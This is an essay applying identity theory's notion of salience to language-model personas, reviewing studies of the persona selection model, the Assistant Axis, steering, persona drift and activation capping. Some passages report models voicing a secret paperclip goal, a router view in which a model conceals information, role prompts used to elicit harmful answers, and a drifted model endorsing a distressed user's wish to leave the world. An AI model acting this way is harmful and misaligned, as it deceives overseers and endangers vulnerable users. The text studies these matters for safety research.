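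Scholars disagree about how much identity theory and social identity theory differ. Hogg, Terry and White (1995), in *A Tale of Two Theories*, found marked differences, including in how each treats salience and social context. They suggested that identity theory may be better at explaining chronic identities, which people carry everywhere, and interactions between individuals. They thought social identity theory may be more useful for explaining relations between groups and the details of how identities become active. Stets and Burke see most of the differences as matters of emphasis and think the theories will eventually merge. *Interpersonal networks and social categories* contributes to this merger with a model that combines the theories by distinguishing levels of social context.

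Stets and Burke's view of salience seems right, as long as researchers distinguish the term's two meanings. Stryker's theory concerns how likely an identity is to become active across situations, and Oakes's account concerns when it does. They would conflict only if one left nothing for the other to explain. For example, if people with very different relationships always saw themselves the same way in the same meeting, it would be hard to see what Stryker's concept of salience added.

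### Identities that need a prompt

The questionnaire in *Chronic and contextual identity salience* measures chronic salience with items such as "My [X] identity is often at the forefront of my mind," and contextual salience with items such as "I only think about my [X] identity when prompted."

Among 414 gay men, those who thought about being gay more of the time were somewhat less likely to think about it only when prompted. The correlation between the two scores was −0.28, so each accounts for only about 8 percent of the variation in the other. If the scales measured opposite ends of one quality, the correlation would be much closer to −1. In a follow-up with 318 people from sexual and gender minorities, both scores were stable when participants answered again, so even the tendency to depend on prompts seems to be a lasting trait.

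This suggests that a single ranking doesn't capture why a person acts on an identity. Marta and another mother might act as mothers equally often, Marta because the identity is always on her mind and the other woman because she spends her days among people who bring it up. Their identities as mothers would be equally salient in Stryker's sense, but Marta should be more likely to act as a mother at the airport, where nobody brings it up.

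However, the questionnaire can't settle how much the situation matters. It measures whether people need a prompt, but not which prompts work. The word "only" is also a problem, because a man who thinks about being gay all day, and even more when somebody mentions it, would have to disagree that he thinks about it only when prompted. He would then score low on contextual salience even though situations affect him.

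### Does the scope condition protect the theory?

If Marta takes the shift instead of going to the concert, a defender of Stryker's theory could argue that she was not really free to refuse, perhaps because the station was short of staff or she owed her colleague a favor. If researchers can decide whether she was free after they know what she did, no choice can count against the theory.

Every theory applies to some things and not others, so a scope condition isn't a fault in itself. The condition is harmless if researchers decide which situations are open before they know what people chose. This requires a measure of openness that doesn't depend on the choice.

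*A Review and Synthesis of Situational Strength in the Organizational Sciences* (2009) sorts existing measures of situational strength into four groups: constraints, consequences, clarity and consistency. Researchers could turn each into a question about Marta's evening.

| Feature | Question to ask beforehand | Marta's evening |
|---|---|---|
| Constraints | Would anything prevent her from doing either? | No |
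| Consequences | Would either option cost her much more than the other? | No, since others can replace her at both |
| Clarity | Is it clear what people expect of her? | Yes |
| Consistency | Do they all expect the same thing? | No |

Constraints and consequences determine whether the evening is open. Marta's three situations differ in clarity and consistency. People's expectations are clear and consistent when the man collapses, clear but inconsistent on the evening of the concert, and unclear at the airport.

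Other paramedics who have children can answer these questions better than Marta can. A woman whose identity as a mother is extremely salient may feel that she could not miss the concert, and so report that she had no choice. Researchers who then excluded her evening as closed would discard a case in which salience had its strongest effect. They would do better to describe the evening to the other paramedics and count it as open only if most of them, whatever their own hierarchies, consider both options reasonable.

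Researchers also have to decide which situations to ask about. Saucier, BelBahar and Fernandez (2007), who studied personality, point out that a list drawn from published research would reflect what social psychologists find interesting, so they asked ordinary people what affects how they express their own traits. People may be wrong about this, but they mention a wide range of influences. Parents could similarly list what stops them from acting as parents when they would like to, and might well name things researchers would miss, such as a broken car or a boss who dislikes phone calls.

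Another possible measure is how uniformly people behave. If 98 out of 100 paramedics do the same thing, the situation probably leaves little choice. But uniform behavior can also come from similar identities. Nearly everyone in the audience at a school concert is acting as a parent, and that may be because the parents who would rather work stayed at work. If so, it would be a mistake to count the concert as a closed situation.

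An experiment could avoid this by varying how open the situation is. An ambulance service could draw lots each week to decide which staff may swap shifts freely and which must work as scheduled. Researchers would measure the salience of everyone's parent and paramedic identities beforehand, then record who attended school concerts and other family events that clashed with a shift. Salience should predict attendance among staff who could swap and make little difference among those who couldn't. If it didn't predict attendance even in the first group, a defender of the theory could not easily blame the situation, because the service would have chosen at random who was free to go.

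## What personas can a language model enact, and why is the assistant the default?

A language model can write as many kinds of speakers, from doctors and politicians to pirates and ghosts, because it learned from text by or about all of them. It usually writes as a helpful AI assistant because its developers train it further on conversations in which that character answers.

### From predicting text to answering questions

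Developers first train a language model to predict how text continues. They give it parts of books, news articles, forum discussions and computer programs, and adjust it so that it assigns a higher probability to what came next. This produces a base model, which continues documents rather than answering questions. For example, if it is given the first half of an argument on a web forum, it will probably write another angry reply.

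To predict text well, a model needs information about whoever is speaking. *The Persona Selection Model* (2026), by Marks, Lindsey and Olah of the AI company Anthropic, illustrates this with a story in which Linda asks a former colleague, David, to recommend her for a job that he secretly wants himself. A plausible continuation depends on what David wants and what Linda doesn't know. In learning to predict text, a model learns to write as such characters, which the paper calls personas.

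A persona is broader than a role identity. *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (2026) defines a persona as the traits, values, style and other characteristics that persist across one speaker's documents, so someone who writes formally at work and casually to friends has a single persona. Marta's identities as a mother and a paramedic would also belong to one persona. A model's personas are therefore more like different people than like the different identities of one person. To apply identity theory, we have to treat the model as if it were the person and the personas as its identities.

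A base model can act as a crude assistant without further training. If it receives a transcript that ends just before an assistant answers a user's question, it will write the answer. In 2021, Askell and colleagues put fourteen sample conversations with a helpful assistant before the user's question, which made a helpful answer the most probable continuation.

Post-training makes the samples unnecessary. Developers train the model on many conversations between a user and an assistant to make helpful and accurate answers more probable and harmful or inaccurate ones less so. The model then writes as the assistant by default, at least when the text is laid out as a conversation. When Marks and colleagues gave Claude Opus 4.6 a request for a poem about cats without the usual markers of who is speaking, it continued the request as if it were part of a programmer's file instead of writing a poem.

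### The persona selection model

According to the persona selection model, base models learn to simulate many characters, including real people, fictional people and AI systems. On this view, post-training picks out and refines one of them, the assistant, so that its traits largely determine how the finished system behaves.

Marks and colleagues credit the idea to earlier work by Andreas (2022), janus (2022), Hubinger and colleagues (2023), Shanahan and colleagues (2023), Byrnes (2024) and nostalgebraist (2025). These writers differed in how much importance they gave the assistant. In *Where is the Mind?*, Beckmann and Butlin (2026) contrast two pictures. In the early one, which they attribute to janus and Shanahan, a model can play any of a wide range of short-lived characters. In the more recent one, post-training gives one character a special place, and by default the model works by predicting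 what that character would do.

Some of the evidence for the persona selection model comes from behavior that developers had no apparent reason to train. When someone asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 why humans crave sugar, its answer referred to "our ancestors" and "our biology". In another test, researchers started Claude Opus 4's private reasoning with words about hiding a secret goal, and the model went on to write that the goal was making paperclips. Paperclips are a standard example in stories about AI takeover, so the model probably drew on AI characters in its training data.

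The sugar example is weaker because most articles about sugar cravings also say "our ancestors". The model may have used the usual wording for the topic without writing as a human character.

Models also make mistakes that no educated person would make, such as stating that 9.11 is greater than 9.9. Marks and colleagues suggest that the model is still simulating the assistant in these cases but lacks the ability to do it well. This is reasonable, but the same explanation could account for almost any strange behavior, much as a defender of Stryker could declare a situation closed after seeing what someone chose. A fair test would first establish that a model can do a task, then check whether it does the task as the assistant character would.

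### Is there anything behind the character?

Even if post-training selects a character, that character might not explain everything the system does. Marks and colleagues describe a range of views on this. At one end, the model is like an operating system running a simulation that contains the assistant, and any aims belong to the assistant. At the other end, the model is like a shoggoth, a tentacled monster from horror fiction, wearing the assistant as a mask. On this view, the model has its own aims and could drop the character to pursue them.

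The router view falls between these, and holds that post-training creates a simple mechanism that selects which persona to enact. Suppose a model can write as Alice, who knows about events up to 2025, or as Bob, who knows about events up to 2020. If developers train the model to deny knowledge of the 2024 Olympics, it could learn to write as Bob when the Olympics come up and as Alice most of the time. The system would then conceal information it has, although neither character lies. This view comes closest to Stryker's question because it concerns what determines which character appears.

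One experiment shows that post-training affects more than what the model writes as the assistant. The researchers wrote a message in which a user offers one of two tasks, depending on a coin flip. Heads meant a probability problem about dice, and tails meant planning to poison a city's water supply. They stopped the message just before the result and had Claude Sonnet 4.5 finish the user's sentence. It wrote "heads" 88 percent of the time and "tails" 1 percent. Across many versions of the test, the base model typically gave each result a probability of about 50 percent.

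The result could fit the shoggoth view, if the model itself prefers the harmless task, or the operating system view, if post-training has made the assistant's traits more likely in everything the model writes, including the user's lines. The cat poem counts somewhat against the shoggoth view, since we might expect a model with strong aims of its own to show some sign of them outside conversations.

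There is also a more general argument for the persona view: base models can already simulate characters who pursue goals, and adapting this ability is probably an easier way to produce a good assistant than learning to pursue goals from scratch. But computers have learned to play chess and Go at a superhuman level without any human examples, so training can produce goal-directed behavior that doesn't come from a persona. Such behavior may become more common as developers do more post-training. Marks and colleagues are unsure which view is right, and say that their observations provide little evidence either way.

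### How researchers mapped personas

Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026), in *The Assistant Axis*, looked for the assistant's place among other personas inside three chat models: Google's Gemma 2 27B, Alibaba's Qwen 3 32B and Meta's Llama 3.3 70B. All three are open models, which means that anyone can download them and examine the numbers they compute. For each model, the procedure was as follows:

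1. The researchers listed 275 roles, such as gamer, oracle and hive, and wrote five instructions for each that told the model to take on the role.
2. They combined each instruction with 240 questions that different characters should answer differently, such as how they view people who take credit for others' work. This gave 1,200 answers per role.
3. Another language model judged whether each answer was fully in character, partly in character (the model still identified itself as an AI), or not in character at all.
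4. For the answers that were fully or partly in character, the researchers recorded the model's activations, which are the numbers it computes internally as it writes. They averaged these to get one long list of numbers, or vector, for each role. Some roles had two vectors, one for each kind of answer.
5. They used principal component analysis to find the main ways in which the vectors differed.

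Principal component analysis first finds the direction, or component, along which the vectors vary most. If *r*ᵢ is the vector for one role and *m* is the average of all the vectors, this is the direction *u*, with length 1, that makes the sum of ((*r*ᵢ − *m*) · *u*)² as large as possible. Each later component is the direction at right angles to all the earlier ones that accounts for the most remaining variation. The table shows how many components it took to account for 70 percent of the variation between vectors, and some of the traits most similar to each model's default.

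| Model | Role vectors | Components needed | Traits close to the default |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 27B | 448 | 4 | Calm, methodical, conscientious |
| Qwen 3 32B | 463 | 8 | Pensive, educational, meticulous |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 377 | 19 | Strategic, patient, diplomatic |

The first component was much the same in every model, with the roles' positions on it correlating at more than 0.92 between any two models. In Llama, it ran from characters such as ghost, hermit and wraith to roles such as tutor, reviewer and consultant. The other components were less consistent. On the second, the correlation was 0.89 between Qwen and Llama, but no more than about 0.61 between either of them and Gemma.

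Lu and colleagues found the default by asking the same 240 questions without assigning a role. If the two most extreme roles on each component are placed at 0 and 1, the default was only 0.03 from one end of the first component. On the next nine, it was fairly close to the middle, between 0.27 and 0.50 from the nearer end. The default therefore differs from most other personas mainly on the first component, which the researchers interpret as similarity to the assistant.

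This finding is informative because the researchers calculated the components from the roles alone, so the method did not force the default assistant to one end. But some vectors came from partly in-character answers, in which the model still called itself an AI. Mixing these with fully in-character answers may have helped make similarity to the assistant the main difference among the vectors. Repeating the analysis with only fully in-character answers would show how much this matters.

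### The Assistant Axis

Lu and colleagues also measured similarity to the assistant more directly. They took the average vector for the default assistant and subtracted the average vector for roles the model had played fully in character. They call the resulting direction the Assistant Axis. A persona's position on the axis is how far its vector extends in that direction.

In this invented example, each vector has only two numbers, whereas real ones have thousands.

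| Persona | Vector | Position on the axis |
|---|---|---|
| Default assistant | (8, 3) | 8 |
| Reviewer | (7, 4) | 7 |
| Angel | (1, 1) | 1 |
| Demon | (1, 4) | 1 |

The three roles average (3, 3). Subtracting this average from the default gives the axis (5, 0), so only the first number affects a persona's position on it. The reviewer is close to the assistant. The angel and the demon have the same position, although their vectors differ, because the axis measures only how similar a persona is to the assistant. Lu and colleagues found that the real vectors for angel and demon were also about equally far from the assistant.

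The default is bound to be further along this axis than the average role, because the researchers defined the axis as the difference between the two. The more interesting result is that the axis resembles the first principal component. Their cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for directions at right angles, was above 0.71 at the middle layer of each model. Two directions with a similarity of 0.71 are about 45 degrees apart, so they are related but far from identical.

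Yoo, Rozen and Harris (2026), in *The Assistant Persona Differs Across Languages in Activation Space*, partly replicated the axis in Qwen 3 32B, using only 30 of the roles and 50 of the questions. Their English version had a similarity of 0.964 to the published axis, which suggests that the result does not depend much on the choice of roles and questions. However, they used the same model and method as the original study.

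When they repeated the procedure in 30 other languages, the similarity to their English axis ranged from 0.911 for Spanish to 0.378 for Swahili. Random variation probably doesn't explain the Swahili result, since two separate Swahili versions had a similarity of 0.886 to each other. The translations may explain some of it, because a language model produced them and no human checked them. Still, Qwen does not seem to have the same assistant persona in every language.

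### Was the assistant already in the base model?

If post-training selects a character that the base model could already write as, the base model should show signs of that character. Lu and colleagues looked for these signs in two ways.

They first gave the base version of Gemma the answers that its chat version had written in each role, and repeated their analysis on the base model's activations. The first component had a similarity of 0.93 to the chat model's. However, the characters already differed in the text the base model was given. The result shows that the base model represents the differences between a ghost and a reviewer much as the chat model does, but not that it would write as either of them.

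The other test examined what base models write. The researchers took the Assistant Axis from the chat versions of Gemma 2 27B and Llama 3.1 70B and added it to the activations of the base versions, a technique called steering, as the base versions completed openings such as "My job is to" and "I would describe myself as". They collected 400 completions of each opening at each steering strength.

Steering toward the assistant made the base models describe themselves more often as people in supportive professions, such as therapists and consultants, and less often as having a religious purpose. The models also mentioned traits such as friendliness, kindness and helpfulness more often. Lu and colleagues conclude that the assistant persona inherits mainly from helpful human characters in the base model, and that post-training adds features such as being an AI.

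The steering result is good evidence that the axis already means something in a base model. It is weaker evidence about how post-training produced the assistant, because steering along a direction for politeness or office work might have produced many of the same completions. Human characters may not be the assistant's only source. Marks and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Templeton and colleagues in which internal features related to chatbots, such as Amazon's Alexa, were often active during conversations with an assistant.

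*Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (Moskvoretskii, Glandorf and colleagues, 2026) tested the transfer in the opposite direction, from base model to chat model. The researchers found directions for being evil, sycophantic, impolite and humorous in copies of the open model OLMo-3-7B saved at different points in its training, and used them to steer the finished chat model. Usable directions appeared within the first 0.22 percent of the base model's training, although the humor direction barely worked even at the end. The earliest directions had a similarity of only about 0.3 to their final versions, so later training changed them a great deal.

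This supports the claim that post-training adapts what is already there, but it concerns single traits rather than the assistant as a whole. The same is true of *Whether, Not Which* (2026), which reports that emotion is as easy to detect in base models' activations as in chat models'. A model could represent anger and kindness before post-training without having a character that combines traits as the assistant does.

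### Do other personas replace the assistant?

Danilov, Nourbakhsh and colleagues (2026), in *Many Are My Names*, found that switching personas in Gemma-3-4B, a small chat model, is more complicated than replacing the assistant with another character. They used sparse autoencoders, which break a model's activations into features that people can often interpret. They compared the model answering as the assistant, answering as one of four assigned characters (a janitor, an English teacher, a factory robot and a dog), and writing stories.

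The assigned characters kept many of the assistant's features. One feature, which makes the model validate the user's emotions, was active in at least 99.5 percent of samples for the assistant and all four characters, including the dog. In stories, nearly all the features for the assistant's traits and identity were active in at most 2.2 percent of samples. Danilov and colleagues conclude that an assigned character adds to the assistant rather than replacing it, whereas a character in a story does not have the assistant at its core. They report that results from a second small model, Llama-3.1-8B, support their main findings.

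The prompts may partly explain the contrast with stories. The assigned characters were replying to a user, who was often upset, so they had someone to comfort, while the people in the stories did not. A fairer comparison would include stories in which an upset stranger speaks to the character.

If Danilov and colleagues are right, the vector for a pirate would describe the assistant playing a pirate, and a pirate in a novel might have a different place on the map. The comparison with a salience hierarchy would also be less straightforward, because the assistant would not compete with the other personas on equal terms. It would be more like the general identities in Burke's hierarchy of control, such as being a person with high standards, which stay active while someone acts on a more specific identity.

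### Why a position is not a probability

Unlike salience, the default's position at one end of the map does not measure how likely a model is to write as the assistant, because the researchers told the model which role to play and discarded the answers in which it didn't play that role. A role needed only ten suitable answers out of 1,200 to get a vector, so a role the model took on 1 percent of the time could have the same position as one it took on every time.

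Position and probability can even move in opposite directions across languages. Yoo and colleagues found that Qwen's default was further from the assistant end of the English axis in languages that are rare online. But when they assigned it a role, it answered fully in character only 38 percent of the time in the rarest languages, compared with 82 percent in the most common ones. Qwen may just be worse at acting in languages it knows less well, but position alone would still have wrongly predicted that it takes on other roles more readily in them.

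The map may also differ in the most capable models. Lu and colleagues point out that none of the three models they studied was a frontier model, and that none had training in step-by-step reasoning or had it switched on. Their method requires access to a model's activations, which companies generally don't give to outsiders.

Researchers can estimate the probability that a model will enact the assistant persona without that access, by giving it prompts that leave several personas open and counting how often it writes as the assistant.

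## Does the assistant persona win when several personas are possible?

The assistant persona usually wins when a user asks for practical help, even if the prompt also suggests a related role, such as a lawyer. It wins less reliably when a user confides in the model or presses it about its own nature. The evidence is mostly indirect, because researchers have more often measured how closely a model's activations or manner resemble the assistant's than recorded which persona it writes as.

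### How to measure salience in a model

Stryker's definition of salience applies fairly directly to a model. A prompt is open if a model could reasonably answer it as more than one persona. The salience of the assistant persona is the share of open prompts that the model answers as the assistant.

In *Agent Identity Evals*, Perrier and Bennett (2025) propose a similar measure for agents, which are language models set up to plan and act with some independence. They start an agent many times from the same prompt, ask it who it is, and calculate the share of runs that match one expected identity. To measure the assistant's salience, a researcher would count only the runs in which the model answers as the assistant, and would use many open prompts instead of one. A model that answered as a ghost 90 percent of the time would have a very stable identity, but the assistant's salience could be at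 most 10 percent.

This is much easier to measure in a model than in a person. Fifty recorded choices would be too few to show whether a man who acted as a father 60 percent of the time ranked that identity first. A model can answer 1,000 open prompts in separate runs, with no memory of the earlier ones. If it answered 60 percent of them as the assistant, the 95 percent confidence interval would run from about 57 to 63 percent. Running one prompt 1,000 times would give an equally precise estimate, but it would apply only to that prompt.

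Choosing the prompts is harder. If a user asks for help with a spreadsheet, few personas other than the assistant have a reason to help. A remark like "It has rained here all week" is more open, since a janitor or a poet could reply to it as easily as an AI. People who haven't seen the model's answers should judge which prompts are open, just as other paramedics should judge whether Marta was free to skip her shift.

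Even the layout of a prompt can favor one persona, as Claude's response to the unmarked request for a cat poem showed. A researcher would therefore probably see the assistant persona more often when the same remarks are laid out as a chat than as plain text, and should report results for both layouts.

### Why playing a pirate on request proves little

If a user tells a model to answer as a pirate and it does, we learn almost nothing about the salience of the assistant persona. The instruction determines which role to play, just as a man collapsing in the street does for a paramedic. Post-training also rewards models for following instructions, so playing a pirate on request is what a helpful assistant would do, and it doesn't show that the assistant persona is weak.

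Suppose one model answers 99 percent of open prompts as the assistant and another only 60 percent. Both might still play a pirate 98 percent of the time when told to, so measuring how often they follow that instruction would not reveal the difference.

A model that still calls itself an AI after such an instruction gives somewhat better evidence of high salience, because the instruction pushes strongly against that answer. But the model may just be bad at role-play, as Qwen may be in languages that are rare online.

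Some instructions leave the choice of persona partly open. If the prompt says "You are a lawyer", a model can follow the instruction by answering as an AI that gives legal advice or as a human lawyer with a name and an office.

### Fifty roles that leave room for the assistant

Lu and colleagues used roles of this kind to test how readily Gemma, Qwen and Llama give up their identity as an AI. They chose 50 roles near the assistant's end of the Assistant Axis, including researcher, debugger and lawyer. They combined each role with four instructions and five questions such as "Who are you?", for 1,000 combinations in total. Another language model classified each answer as coming from the assistant, a human character, a nonhuman character or a mystical one.

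Without any interference, the models typically took on the job but kept their identity as an AI. For example, when Qwen was told to be an economist and asked where it came from, it answered that a laboratory at Alibaba had developed it.

The researchers then steered the models away from the assistant by changing their activations as they wrote. The steered Qwen answered the same question by claiming to have been born in São Paulo. When it received the role of debugger, it called itself Alex Carter and claimed more than ten years of experience. All three models gave up the assistant identity more often when steered this way, but they replaced it with different things:

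- Llama was the most likely to take on another persona, and its new personas were about evenly split between human and nonhuman.
- Gemma mostly became nonhuman characters, such as ones with software-like names.
- Qwen was the most likely to become a human with a life history.

Lu and colleagues picked these 50 roles partly because they had seen that models usually kept their AI identity when playing them. The result without steering is therefore weaker evidence of high salience than it would be for roles chosen at random, and it can't be used to estimate how often models keep the assistant identity under role instructions in general.

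The steering result is more informative because changing the position on the axis changed how often the models wrote as someone other than the assistant, even though a persona's position is not a probability. We would expect this if the axis represents something that helps determine which persona appears.

Whatever appears when steering weakens the assistant persona may not be the next persona in the model's hierarchy. The prompts named a role, so a steered model that writes as a human economist may only be following its instruction more fully. With stronger steering, Llama and Gemma moved toward mystical, theatrical prose, but steering that far may damage the model's usual way of writing rather than reveal a second-ranked persona.

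### Which conversations move a model away from the assistant?

Lu and colleagues also studied conversations in which nobody gave the model a role at the start. The conversations covered coding, writing, therapy-like discussion of personal problems, and philosophy about AI. For each subject, they wrote five kinds of user and 20 topics per user, which gave 100 conversations per subject of up to 15 turns each. Three other models took turns playing the user so that the result would not depend on the habits of any one of them.

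During coding and writing, the models drifted only slightly and stayed in their normal range on the axis. In therapy-like and philosophical conversations, they moved well away from the assistant persona. All three models showed this pattern, whichever model played the user.

The researchers then looked at individual messages. Requests for a checklist, a technical explanation, an edit or practical advice kept the models close to the assistant persona. The models moved away from it when users disclosed something painful, demanded to know what being a model feels like, or complained that the model was hiding behind its training. Requests for a particular voice in a piece of writing also moved the models away, but these requests partly limit the choice of persona, because the user has asked the model to sound like someone else.

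Danilov and colleagues found something similar in smaller models. They identified a feature in Gemma-3-4B that is active when the model writes from inside a character, with dramatic language and sometimes stage directions. It was active in about 4 percent of the default assistant's answers, but in 23 percent when users expressed stress and 16 percent when they expressed anger. In longer conversations, Gemma switched to this way of writing at once, while Llama-3.1-8B moved into it over several turns.

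A change of position inside the model need not mean a change of persona. In one of Lu and colleagues' conversations, Llama told a distressed user that it had never interacted with anyone like them before. This could be a new persona, a devoted companion, that has replaced the assistant. It could also be the assistant behaving badly, just as Marta can be short with her son while still acting as his mother. To tell these apart, researchers would have to stop the conversation at that point and check what else had changed, such as whether the model still called itself an AI.

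### What the latest message predicts

To find out what moves a model along the axis, Lu and colleagues converted each of about 15,000 user messages per model into a list of numbers that represents its meaning. They then used ridge regression, which keeps coefficients small to avoid fitting chance patterns, to predict from these numbers where the model's next reply would fall on the axis.

The latest message accounted for 53 to 77 percent of the variation in a model's position, but only about 10 percent of the variation in how far the model had moved since its previous reply. Lu and colleagues conclude that a model's position depends mostly on the latest message rather than on its previous position.

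The low figure for movement is consistent with this. If the latest message accounts for 65 percent of the variation in position and the rest is random, the change from one reply to the next depends on both the latest message and the one before it. If the two messages were unrelated, the latest would account for about 33 percent of the variation in the change. But people tend to stay on a subject, so their messages have similar effects. If the effects of consecutive messages correlated at 0.55, the figure would fall to about 10 percent, even though the model's earlier position had no influence.

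If each message instead moved the model some distance from its previous position, the latest message should have predicted the movement better. The results are therefore some evidence against the idea that models drift through many small shifts that add up.

They do not show that the rest of the conversation is unimportant. A message about hands that shook during a pottery class most likely comes from a therapy-like conversation, in which earlier messages were also emotional. The effect that the regression assigns to the latest message could therefore come from all of them. Lu and colleagues acknowledge that each message depends on the conversation before it. Researchers could separate the effect of the latest message from that of earlier ones by placing the same final message after different conversations. Two studies of long-running agents came close to doing this.

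### The same question after a long coding session

In *ContextEcho*, Ding, Yu and colleagues (2026) tested whether models still sound like assistants after hours of programming work. They collected 57 real sessions, mostly software engineering, from 29 people. At chosen points they copied the session so far, asked the copy an unrelated question, such as which programming language it liked best, and discarded the copy so that the question didn't affect the original session.

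Another model scored each answer from 0 (drifted) to 3 (fully assistant-like). For comparison, Ding and colleagues asked the same questions after meaningless filler text of the same length:

drift gap = average score after filler − average score after the real session

For example, after filler text a model might say that it has no preferences, and after the real session it might say that it prefers Python because the feedback is instant. If the scores were 3 and 0, the gap for that question would be 3.

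Of the 23 models tested in one session, 17 had an average gap of at least 0.30. Among the 22 models tested at every point in the session, the averages ranged from −0.15 to 0.83. Across the whole collection, the drift was already present at the first checkpoint and declined slightly afterward. It persisted after compaction, in which the software shortens the earlier conversation to save space. In tests added in September 2026, Claude Opus 5 had a gap of 1.20, GPT-6 had almost none, and Claude Fable 5.1 was in between.

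These results don't necessarily conflict with the stability that Lu and colleagues found during coding, because the two studies asked the models different kinds of questions. Lu and colleagues measured replies to coding questions, which call for an assistant, while Ding and colleagues told the model to set the coding aside and asked about its tastes. A nurse may likewise sound much less professional when a colleague asks about her weekend than when she is taking a patient's blood pressure.

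The drift in *ContextEcho* is also mostly a change in manner. When asked directly, the models still identified themselves much as before. An assistant that prefers Python may be the same persona with looser habits, so a gap of 1.20 does not show that another persona has outranked it.

The size of the gap is uncertain too. Five models that judged Claude Sonnet 5's answers disagreed about whether there was any drift on average, although every family of judges agreed on which of four models drifted more. The 23 models also continued a session that Claude had written, so some of them may have been imitating Claude's manner rather than losing their own.

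### An agent called Paul

*The Persona Is Still There, but Who Is Speaking?* (Fraile Navarro, 2026) studies a case in which two identities were available and the instruction favoring one of them disappeared. In February 2026, an agent running on Claude Opus 4.5 under the name Paul began to treat Paul as somebody else. The agent had been answering automatic messages that checked whether it had anything to do, and Fraile Navarro at first suspected that their repetition had worn the persona away.

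The cause was a software fault. The software supplied the description of Paul when a session began but left it out of later turns, although the record of Paul's conversations remained. Fraile Navarro recreated both conditions and found that none of 20 sessions went wrong when the description was supplied on every turn, compared with 37 of 40 when it was supplied only at the start. In 31 of these the agent treated Paul as another party, and in others it failed to recognize how the user was contacting it or gave only an automatic acknowledgment. Varying the number of automatic messages from one to 15 made no clear difference to how often this happened.

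Agents could also change identity without any visible sign. In 13 of the 37 failed sessions, the agent behaved normally again after the user corrected it. But when Fraile Navarro asked 18 agents that had recovered in this way who was speaking, only one answered as Paul, and most of the others called themselves Claude. All 17 agents that still had the description answered as Paul.

Of these experiments, this one comes closest to testing salience, because the agent could have continued as Paul and had no instruction to stop. It nearly always took the assistant persona, but a long set of instructions from Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, was still in place and may have favored Claude. The study also covers only one model and one kind of software.

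Conversation could sometimes sustain the Paul persona. When a human exchange full of references to the persona replaced the automatic messages, none of 20 agents treated Paul as someone else. But that result concerns only the agents' behavior, and in another test, ten agents that had behaved normally all called themselves Claude when asked.

Assigned personas fade in ordinary conversations too. *Prompting Against Persona Drift* (2026) reviews several studies of this, including one by Li and colleagues (2024), who found that models had drifted significantly from their instructions within eight rounds. In another, models gradually stopped observing the limits that users had set and returned to their default way of answering. The term "persona drift" can be misleading when it covers both movement toward the assistant, as when a model stops playing a pirate, and movement away from it, as when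 a model becomes a distressed user's devoted companion.

### What happens when nobody needs help?

The airport example showed what Marta might do when she didn't have to act as a mother or a paramedic. The nearest equivalent for a model may be a conversation with a copy of itself, since neither copy has a user to help.

Ko and Geiping (2026), in *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations*, had models debate copies of themselves for 20 turns on controversial subjects. The conversations began alike, but each model's replies settled into a style of its own. Ko and Geiping compared each model's final replies with those of the most similar other model, dividing the average squared distance between the two sets by the spread within the model's own set. The ratio was at least 1.5 for every model, so the models remained distinguishable, as they did when Ko and Geiping assigned no side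 in the debate.

When different models debated each other, Claude Haiku drew its partners toward its own style, including its tendency to comment on the conversation, while GPT-4.1 nano was easily influenced.

A model can settle into a stable style that is not the assistant's. Ko and Geiping cite a 2025 Anthropic report that more than 90 percent of conversations between copies of Claude Opus 4 moved, without instruction, from philosophy to mutual gratitude and then to exchanges of symbols. If exchanging symbols does not count as acting as the assistant, the assistant persona often does not last when nobody asks for anything. But each copy was responding to the other's enthusiasm, so even this situation pushed the model in a particular direction.

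### Is it riskier for a model to be far from the assistant?

Lu and colleagues tested whether models give more harmful answers when they are further from the assistant persona. They combined 275 role instructions with ten harmless questions to produce 2,750 opening exchanges, and measured the model's position on the axis in each. They then followed each exchange with 440 harmful questions, one at a time.

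Models that were further from the assistant persona after the opening gave harmful answers more often, with correlations between 0.39 and 0.52. Distance therefore accounted for about 15 to 27 percent of the differences between openings. Models near the assistant end of the axis very rarely gave harmful answers. Among distant roles, the character mattered a great deal. For example, a demon gave more harmful answers than an angel at about the same distance.

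Distance from the assistant persona seems to make harm possible rather than cause it. The assistant has learned to refuse certain requests, and other characters might not refuse them. This experiment used assigned roles, so it doesn't show that a model that drifts during a sad conversation is equally dangerous. Lu and colleagues' individual conversations suggest it can be. In one, Llama endorsed a user's wish to leave the world behind.

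They also tried to prevent such answers by limiting how far a model could move, which they call activation capping. At each chosen layer of the model, they replaced the activations *h* with

*h* − *v* × min(*h* · *v* − *τ*, 0)

Here *v* is a vector of length 1 along the Assistant Axis, and *τ* is the lowest position that capping allows. In the earlier invented example, the reviewer had a position of 7 and the angel a position of 1. If *τ* is 6, the formula doesn't change the reviewer's vector, but it changes the angel's from (1, 1) to (6, 1). The angel keeps its second number, so capping makes it more like the assistant without removing everything else about it.

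People sometimes write role prompts to get harmful answers from a model. Capping reduced such answers by nearly 60 percent in Qwen and Llama (roughly 50 percent, according to Anthropic's summary of the research) without lowering scores on tests of instruction following, knowledge, mathematics and emotional intelligence. When the researchers replayed the conversation with the distressed user, the capped Llama recognized the signs of serious distress and gently suggested contact with other people.

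Lu and colleagues chose the best of many settings partly by how well each reduced harmful answers, so the reduction may be smaller on new prompts. The user's messages also stayed the same when the conversations were replayed, whereas a real person would respond to the better advice.

The limit may not suit other languages either. Yoo and colleagues found that Qwen's ordinary assistant fell below the English limit in all 30 other languages they tested. A limit set for English would therefore alter the model in those languages even when it was behaving normally.

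### A stable ranking or a product of context?

Models stay near the assistant persona in some conversations and leave it in others, which has two possible explanations. A model may have a lasting tendency to write as the assistant that some situations override. Or each context may produce its own most likely persona, in which case the assistant only seems to rank first because most people ask models for help.

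The earlier formula for Marta's choices also applies here. In this case, *s* is a model's lasting tendency toward the assistant, and *p* is how strongly a message favors something else. The invented figures below show how often two models would answer as the assistant if Model A had a higher *s* and each kind of message had the same *p* for both.

| Message | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Practical question | 99% | 95% |
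| Remark about the weather | 90% | 64% |
| Painful disclosure | 60% | 23% |

Context strongly affects how both models answer, but Model A's odds of answering as the assistant are about five times Model B's in every row. If the models had no lasting tendencies, knowing which one stayed closer to the assistant with one kind of message would not help predict which would do so with another.

The latest message can therefore have a large effect even if the ranking is stable. Stryker could accept the effect of a painful disclosure, just as he could accept the effect of the agenda on Marta in her meeting. He would find it harder to explain if the assistant persona had no advantage when the situation favored no particular persona.

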